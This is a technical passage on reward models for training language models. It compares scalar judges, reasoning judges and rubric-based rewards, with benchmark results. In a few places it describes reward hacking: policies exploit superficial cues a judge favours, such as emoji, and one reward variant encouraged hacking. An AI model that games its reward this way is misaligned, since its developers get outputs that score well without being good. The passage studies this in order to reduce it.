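One reply to the person with the headache might be warm, long and well organized but leave out the symptom that calls for an ambulance, while another is curt but complete. To score both on a single scale, a scalar judge has to weigh tone, length, accuracy and harm against each other. It learns those weights from its training pairs, and nobody can read them from the score. If the first reply gets 1.4, a doctor can't tell whether the judge failed to detect the omission or detected it and gave more weight to the warm tone. This is a particular drawback for global properties such as coherence, because a verdict that a story is incoherent is much easier to check if it identifies the two passages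 that conflict.

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an older Skywork judge score answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The judge gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. The scores don't show whether the judge lacked the fact about Farah or favored a more famous name. The training loss may also contribute to the gap between the two correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that the loss can't record a tie, so a label on two equally good outputs still pushes their scores apart.

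RM-Bench tests whether a judge's score reflects substance more than style. In its easy pairs the style favors the better answer, and in its hard pairs it favors the worse one. An older Skywork judge with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so style outweighed substance on the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports almost the same drop, from 87.6% to 42.4%, for a judge a third of that size trained on the older Skywork data. This suggests that the data was more responsible than the model's size. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that judges trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format, although they describe this finding as under-studied.

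### Scores for separate attributes

Predicting several scores is one way to make the mixture visible. NVIDIA's HelpSteer data makes this possible because it has separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and coherence. ArmoRM, a judge from 2024, predicts 19 attributes and weights each one according to the prompt. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a simpler design that averages five scores with equal weights.

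Separate attribute scores let a developer see that a reply scored badly on accuracy, but averaging them into a final score can hide this. With five attributes, a reply that gets 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else averages 4.2, so it ranks above a reply that gets 4 on all five. A minimum score for accuracy would prevent that, but someone has to choose the minimum. The attribute scores also come without reasons.

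Good attribute ratings are scarcer than preference pairs, so judges trained on them are often weaker. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary scalar judge and an attribute judge separately and combined their scores. When they used the combination to pick the best of many outputs, a stronger reference judge rated its choices below those of the scalar judge alone. They then trained both kinds of score on top of one shared language model, which worked better than either approach. The ordinary score from this joint model did about as well as the average of all its scores, so learning the attributes apparently improved the model's internal representation of quality even when the attribute scores went unused.

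### Regression on ratings

If raters score each output, a judge can learn to predict the rating by minimizing $(r - h)^2$, where $r$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the human rating. This determines the offset for each prompt, because adding 10 to every score would now increase the loss. It also lets two outputs tie. But the judge also learns any differences in how raters use the scale, and HelpSteer3's two rating companies differed noticeably in how firm their verdicts were.

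Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained judges that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average rating. When judges with 1.7 billion parameters selected responses across prompts, including this average in the loss raised the mean rating of their selections by 0.118 points. Leaving it out made them slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, 76.1% against 75.3%. Regression therefore looks more useful for filtering a dataset than for GRPO.

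### Ensembles and coarser scores

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges. If three judges give an output 3, 3 and −2, a developer could use the average, 1.33, or more cautiously the minimum, −2. Developers can also subtract a penalty when the judges disagree. Running several large models takes a lot of compute, so *UMM-RM* (2025) also lists designs that need less, such as one language model with several final layers, or a single judge made by averaging the parameters of several.

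Ensembles of judges correct errors that differ from judge to judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and that judges built from separately pretrained models worked better together than judges that differed only in their later training. Some hacking remained because all the judges made similar mistakes. Disagreement among judges can be a weak sign of error for the same reason. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which disagreement among judges built from one language model was only weakly related to their errors.

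Viswanathan and colleagues approximated an ensemble with little compute by scoring each output four times with a random 2% of the network switched off. Averaging the four scores didn't help, but it did help to use their spread to identify outputs that were too close to separate, then group those outputs and give them the same reward. For the older Skywork judge, the share of equally good pairs that it treated as equal rose from 42.4% to 52.5%, while the share of unequal pairs that it ordered correctly fell only from 99.2% to 97.4%. For another judge, correct ordering fell further, from 97.0% to 82.6%. In 24 comparisons of policies trained on raw and grouped scores, grouping clearly helped in 10 and made no clear difference in the other 14.

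### How good current scalar judges are

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so nearly all the improvement over earlier Skywork judges comes from the data and the underlying language models.

| Judge | Parameters | Average on seven tests | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
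| Older Skywork (Gemma 2) | 27 billion | 71.2 | 88.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1), best earlier open judge | 70 billion | 73.8 | 92.1 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with reversed pairs added | 8 billion | 88.6 | 97.6 | 93.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter judge beat a judge about 40 times its size on average. In a run on an early version of the data, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open judge, so the quantity of data alone doesn't explain the result. Among the judges built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, no variant with a modified loss beat the original on average. The starting model still matters, since the two 8-billion-parameter judges trained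 on the same 26 million pairs are 6.5 points apart.

The best judge trained only on those 26 million pairs had its lowest score, 77.3%, on the test that uses real human preferences. That score could be close to the limit set by disagreement between people, in which case better data wouldn't raise it much. The averages also need some caution because tests of judges don't always agree. Liu and colleagues found that raising a judge's score on the original RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve its results elsewhere.

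Skywork-V2 was still competitive in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) compared judges on three tests, and Skywork-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.6, the highest of the scalar judges listed. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, responses chosen by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the range for the six much smaller scalar judges. Some of those scalar judges had probably seen related ratings in training, which would give them a slight advantage.

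Scalar judges are weaker when judging an answer requires reasoning. On the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, a test made of difficult problems, the best Skywork-V2 judge scored 78.6%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 89.8% at its highest effort setting. A scalar judge processes the answer once and returns a score, so it cannot solve the problem first.

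## Judges that reason before they give a verdict

A generative judge is an ordinary language model that keeps its usual final layer, so it answers in text and can solve the problem before giving a verdict. The simplest kind needs no special training. A developer can paste two replies into a chatbot and ask which is better. Since 2025, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train these judges to reason before they answer.

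### From prompt to number

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompts for a family of judges from Meta. The pairwise judge receives a user's question and two responses, labeled A and B. Its instructions are to set out its criteria, compare the responses in detail, write a reference answer where useful, and ignore the responses' order and length. It writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and the letter of the better response between another, so a simple program can find the verdict. The pointwise judge receives one response, with instructions to consider what an ideal response would look like and end with a score from 0 to 10.

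*RM-R1*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), prompts the judge to first classify a question as either reasoning or ordinary chat, which includes safety. For reasoning questions, the judge writes its own solution and compares both responses with it. For chat, it first writes weighted criteria. When it compared two lists of the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It rejected the list with more items because it judged two of them, certain skin lesions and vision loss, to be atypical of the disease.

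Whole-number scores are coarse, so two responses of different quality often get the same one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore use the expected score, the sum of each possible score times the probability the judge gives it:

$$s = \sum_x x \, p(x)$$

Suppose a judge gives one story a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. Its expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. A second story with chances of 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores gets 1.8 + 4.2 + 0.8 = 6.8. If the judge wrote only its most probable score, both stories would get 7 and GRPO would treat them as equally good.

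These probabilities depend on one piece of reasoning. If that reasoning ends with the story deserving a 7, nearly all the probability will fall on 7, even if another attempt would have ended at 5. Averaging several attempts captures this variation but takes more compute. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge on PPE, a benchmark that combines human votes with questions that have known answers. Averaging 32 scores raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 70.0%, partly because fewer responses tied.

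### Training without an answer key

A preference dataset records which of two stories a rater chose, and that label can serve as the correct answer when training a judge. The judge is trained as the policy and writes several judgments of the same pair. A rule checks each verdict against the label, and GRPO reinforces the judgments that match. This makes the reward verifiable even though no one can verify which story is better. Because the reward measures only agreement with the label, the judge also learns any errors and biases in the labels.

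For pairs, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. For scores, Liu and colleagues give partial credit:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{(u - l)^2}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the labeled score, and $u$ and $l$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. On a scale from 0 to 9, if the label is 8, predicting 6 gives a reward of 1 − 4/81 = 0.95, predicting 7 gives 0.99, and predicting 0 gives 0.21.

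A judgment without a valid score earns −1, which outweighs all the other differences. If four judgments earn 1, 0.95, 0.95 and −1, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.62, 0.56, 0.56 and −1.73, so the update mostly discourages the invalid one. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate the reasoning and scores of a stronger reference judge, and reinforcement learning then mainly improved formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

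RM-R1 uses rewards of 1 and −1 for pairs, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 under GRPO because any two reward values give the same advantages. Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless found that adding a penalty for wrong verdicts changed J1's score on RM-Bench from 73.4% to 70.8%, and its score on JudgeBench from 42.0% to 44.9%. If every judgment received one of two rewards, these differences probably come from random variation between training runs, so gaps of two or three points between judges should be interpreted with some caution.

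Judges can be trained without human labels. J1 was trained on 22,000 pairs of responses made with language models. For 17,000 real user requests, a model produced the worse response by altering the request and answering the altered version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, but a judge probably learns more about missed instructions than about dull prose from responses to a slightly altered request.

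### DeepSeek-GRM, J1 and RM-R1

DeepSeek-GRM is a 27-billion-parameter judge that can score one response or several together. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to write principles suited to the request, then a critique of the responses, then a score from 1 to 10 for each. Principles help only if they are good. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It scored 77.8% with principles that had already led to correct scores, although selecting those principles used the right answers, which gave them an advantage.

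In the first training stage, the judge learned to imitate sampled judgments. The researchers discarded judgments that conflicted with the label and left out examples that the judge always got right. For some examples, they put the correct answer in the prompt, but the judge then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage used GRPO and rewarded the judge for giving the best response the highest score.

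DeepSeek-GRM also improves when it judges the same responses repeatedly. Each time, it writes new principles and sees the responses in a new order. The response with the highest total score wins. If three judgments give A scores of 7, 6 and 8 and B scores of 7, 7 and 6, A wins by 21 to 20. A separate scalar judge can estimate which judgments are sound, so that only the better half count. Across four tests, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% with one judgment, 71.0% with 32, and 72.8% with 32 and the filter. On RewardBench, 32 judgments did about as well as one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter model.

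J1 adds a reward for consistency because pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. One version of J1 earned its reward only if it was right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, this reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on the PPE questions with known answers. The pointwise version scores each response alone, so order can't affect its scores, but it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of cases.

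RM-R1 first trains a model to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then applies reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. About a quarter of Claude's first attempts reached the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those using the correct label. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning with the task-dependent prompt raised the score to 90.8%, and adding the imitation stage before it raised the score to 91.4%.

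RM-R1 improved most on earlier scalar judges in mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues report these accuracies on RM-Bench:

| Domain | INF-ORM (scalar, 70 billion parameters) | RM-R1 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.6 | 91.8 |
| Code | 56.8 | 74.1 |
| Chat | 66.3 | 74.2 |
| Safety | 94.8 | 95.4 |

This version of RM-R1 started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about quality. A fairer comparison used the same starting model and data for two judges, but trained one to reason first and the other to give only the answer. Reasoning raised the average score on three tests from 77.4% to 81.2%. The largest gain, from 65.9% to 73.0%, was on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations. This suggests that reasoning can help outside mathematics.

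Training raised the 70-billion-parameter J1 model from 65.7% to 72.9% on the PPE questions with known answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human votes. A 27-billion-parameter scalar judge that DeepSeek trained for comparison scored 68.3% on the same votes. The ceiling set by disagreement between voters must therefore be above 66.3%, so that disagreement can't fully explain J1's small gain.

Good data can matter more than reasoning. Later in 2025, Skywork-V2's 8-billion-parameter scalar judge scored 86.5% on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, compared with 76.7% for the best RM-R1 model.

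### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge comparing a pair has only two possible verdicts, so it can easily be right by luck. Suppose a judge finds the decisive difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40%. It will be right on 80% of all pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Training on labels rewards those correct guesses, and the reasoning written before them, as much as it rewards sound judgments.

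RM-R1's verdict on sickle-cell disease matched the label, but one of its objections was doubtful. Vision loss is a recognized complication of the disease, because misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the eye.

Judges differ in how often they reach a correct verdict through flawed reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. In mathematics, correct answers very rarely came from flawed reasoning.

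*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called "Tips". A human expert preferred response B because A left out the name, broke the limit and used hashtags, but noted that B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini found none and praised B for its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The researchers call choosing the right response for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means that a model hides its real aims during training, and a lucky guess or a superficial reason is no evidence of that.

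The reasons behind a judge's verdict matter even if the policy only ever receives the verdict. A judge that relies on superficial reasons can be right on a fixed test and fail when the outputs change, as they do throughout reinforcement learning. For example, a judge that rewards emoji will be wrong once a policy learns to add emoji to bad answers.

A judge can also hold useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%. Much of this came from surface clues, since choosing the shorter answer scored 79.9%. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the classifier still scored 68.6%, compared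 with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. The method gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored single answers against written criteria.

### Training on written critiques

One remedy is to reward the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. RM-NLHF, a method from Wang and colleagues, does this using the raters' written justifications in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the human's critique and the judge's critique, then measures their overlap with F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's arguments that match the human's and the share of the human's arguments that the judge found. If the judge makes four arguments, the human makes three, and two match, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. Using only the second share as the measure encouraged reward hacking.

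The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. A good critique earns nothing if the verdict is wrong. When the researchers dropped this condition, accuracy fell.

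GPT-5 mini was better at judging whether a critique was sound when it compared the critique with one written by a human. On 49 hand-checked examples, it was right 86% of the time with the comparison and 49% without it. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that human critiques give the model information it wouldn't find by itself.

For pairs that have labels but no human critique, RM-NLHF trains a scalar model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM has to keep learning during training because it otherwise becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change. Rewarding critiques only on pairs with a human critique worked worse than ignoring critiques altogether, probably because similar judgments then earned different rewards in different parts of the data.

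The gains were modest. The critique reward raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for an RM-R1 model of the same size and 71.8% for INF-ORM, a scalar judge with 70 billion parameters. Scalar judges were still ahead at the smaller size, where an older Skywork judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%.

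The critiques themselves improved more clearly. RM-NLHF used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on verdicts alone, and wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the judges' critiques, 87.2% of the programs passed their tests with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's. This is stronger evidence than similarity to human critiques, because it shows that the critiques were useful. In comparisons judged by four other language models, a policy trained with RM-NLHF also won 52.3% of the time against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39.4%.

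Several judges from 2026 use related rewards. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the judge puts first the reasons that match a human's. Its judge reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points higher than with training on verdicts alone. The share of human reasons it recovered rose from 25% to 37%. *R-Align* is stricter and gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and another model finds that the reasoning agrees with a reference.

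In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score critiques without comparing them to a human reference, because a human critique can miss a serious fault. Their method, DeCert, scores whether a critique's claims are sound, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they support the verdict. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

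DeCert then trains the judge to prefer the better of two critiques, including pairs in which both verdicts were correct. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for one trained on the same data using only verdicts. The gain is similar to those from human critiques, without requiring any. But language models list the important differences and check the claims, so a fault they overlook will also go unnoticed in training.

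### What a verdict costs

Written reasoning makes a generative judge slower and more expensive to run than a scalar one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths. They measured each version's agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the reference judge |
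|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 |
| 200 | 86.0 |
| 982 | 89.3 |

The last 3.3 points took almost five times as many tokens. A 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote only a score reached 87.8, so by this measure a larger model could replace most of the reasoning. However, policies trained against reasoning judges behaved very differently from those trained against score-only judges.

Judging the 512 rollouts in one of R1-Zero's training steps would take about 500,000 tokens at 982 tokens per verdict, or about 16 million if each rollout were judged 32 times. Liu and colleagues ran the reasoning judges on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy. Chen and colleagues suggest having the policy write its next batch while the judge scores the current one, which saves time but doesn't reduce computation.

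Pairwise judging multiplies the compute needed, because the number of comparisons, $G(G-1)/2$ for $G$ rollouts, grows roughly with the square of the group size. Going from 8 rollouts to 16 raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. RM-NLHF reduces the number of comparisons with a tournament in which a response drops out after two losses. Eight rollouts then need at most 15 verdicts, and this maximum grows linearly with group size.

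Judges can also save tokens by reasoning only about difficult cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to reason. Its 32-billion-parameter judge scored 79.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for an RM-R1 judge of the same size that was built on a similar Qwen model and always reasons. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scoring and written reasoning in one model, which can switch between them.

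A simple limit on length is riskier. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Its score on JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7% under a limit of 4,096 tokens because some outputs ended before the verdict. A developer who tests a judge without a limit and then imposes one in training could therefore overestimate its accuracy.

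## Rubrics and written principles

A generative judge has to decide what matters in a response before it can decide how good the response is. When RM-R1 compared the two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, it set its own weights for accuracy and comprehensiveness and then applied them. With a rubric, someone writes the criteria in advance, often with weights, and the judge then applies them.

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

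### What a criterion leaves to the judge

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a medical example. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric replaces "is this a good answer?" with seven narrower questions. Four of them show how much judgment is left:

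| Criterion, shortened | Weight | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Whether 130, or a range of 100 to 200, is close enough |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | Whether a passing remark counts as an explanation |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Whether every value has to appear |
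| Mentions that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 2 | Very little |

The rubric supplies the medical knowledge, but the judge will also apply any mistakes in it. If the rubric gave the dose as 150 and that were wrong, replies with the correct dose would lose points.

Programs and fixed rules can check some criteria without relying on a language model's opinion. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a judge that can write and run a short program to count words or find forbidden terms. Programs ran in 58.9% of its training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts a value from the response, and a fixed rule compares it with the right one. The model never sees the right value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the response. On questions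 about images, policies trained this way averaged 77.7% to 78.2% across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for policies trained only on verifiable rewards.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted average:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, while $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

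A verifiable reward is a rubric reward with a single criterion of weight 1. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the criterion is that the final answer is 5, so the reward is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise.

With more criteria, the weights start to matter. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9. Here is how those weights would apply to the two replies about a headache, one warm but missing the urgent warning and the other curt but complete:

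| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the symptoms that call for an ambulance | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains common causes of a new headache | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids promising that the headache is harmless | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The warm reply scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66, and the curt reply scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66. The warm reply's explanation and diary make up for its missing warning, so GRPO would reinforce both replies equally.

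The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. The judge could then give the warm reply a 3 and the curt one a 7, because it doesn't have to add up fixed points for the diary and the ambulance. But nobody can recompute that score from the criteria, so the developer loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from overall scores, and describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

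Another option is to keep the sum but give some criteria strict priority. ReVeR gives one point for each hard rule that a response meets, while all its graded principles add at most 100/101 of a point. A response that meets two rules but scores zero on the principles therefore gets 2, which still beats the 1.99 or so for a response that meets one rule and scores perfectly on the principles. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, which would put the curt reply well ahead.

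Strict rules can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because if every rollout in a group gets zero, every advantage is zero too. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each rollout has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight will all succeed or all fail with probability 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ = 43%. When they trained a model to rewrite search queries, a pass-or-fail reward differed between rollouts in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for a reward that combined several graded parts.

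It is also easy to give a criterion about a mistake the wrong sign. Two sample rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* each include a pitfall with a weight of −1. The medical one describes the mistake, "Does not mention the risks", while the chemistry one describes avoiding it, "must not incorrectly assume". Taken literally, the chemistry pitfall would subtract a point from every answer that avoids the mistake. The experiments used positive weights and wording such as "The response avoids misinformation". The judge's prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which criteria with negative weights describe bad behavior and the judge returns "true" when that behavior is present. Either convention works if the rubric's writer and the judge both follow it.

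### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues built two datasets of about 20,000 prompts each, one for medicine and one for science. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics with access to reference answers, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, which generated 16 rollouts per prompt for GPT-4o mini to judge. Training with rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a plain 1-to-10 score. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%.

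A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. In every case the judge gave one overall score:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
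| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gain, and turning it into a rubric adds the other 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer is no better than the reference answer alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from expert knowledge, whatever form it takes.

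The HealthBench gains may be somewhat inflated because HealthBench scores responses with rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the policy could have learned that judge's biases. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because that test has an answer key.

The weights mattered less than the range of criteria. Policies trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are rarely useful.

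### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench is the main example of rubrics written by experts. It covers 5,000 conversations, each with a "conversation-specific physician-written rubric" (quoted in Wolfe, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*) of nearly ten criteria that can add or subtract points. Few projects can recruit hundreds of physicians, and new prompts would need new criteria.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard needed much less expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the user's intent, each scored 0, 1 or 2. They checked the rubric against expert labels they had held back, then had a language model apply it during training on 79,000 questions. This works because the same four criteria apply to every query, but a hundred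 examples would hardly cover everything that could go wrong in medical advice.

Models can write a separate rubric for every prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for writing criteria that a judge can answer with "yes", "part" or "no", with an instruction to avoid criteria that every response will soon meet. Once every rollout meets a criterion, it adds the same amount to each score and no longer affects the advantages.

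Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one general list in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. The general list had criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, which miss whatever is particular to a question. But a general list is short enough for people to read and debate, whereas nobody is likely to check the medical dataset's criteria, which number about 155,000. Safety judges often start from general written policies, which developers can break into separate true-or-false propositions. Some judges of fiction learn their criteria from expert prose.

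### Missing and overlapping criteria

A poor rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write criteria from the prompt alone and use them to choose between two responses. Its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%, worse than guessing. Ties may explain part of the fall, since both responses often meet a general criterion. In the DeepSeek-GRM tests, Liu and colleagues had also found that GPT-4o did no better with principles it wrote itself.

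Shen and colleagues' method starts with eight responses to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reads them and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Gives sound advice" might become "names the warning signs" and "says how soon to see a doctor". The method drops near-duplicates and any criterion that favors responses from a much weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

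The reasoning behind this is a bound on how often the weighted criteria pick the wrong response:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$$

The vector $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion identifies the better response, and $\Sigma$ describes how noisy the criteria are and how correlated their errors are. With equal weights, four independent and equally good criteria make the exponent four times as large as one criterion does, while four copies of the same criterion leave it unchanged.

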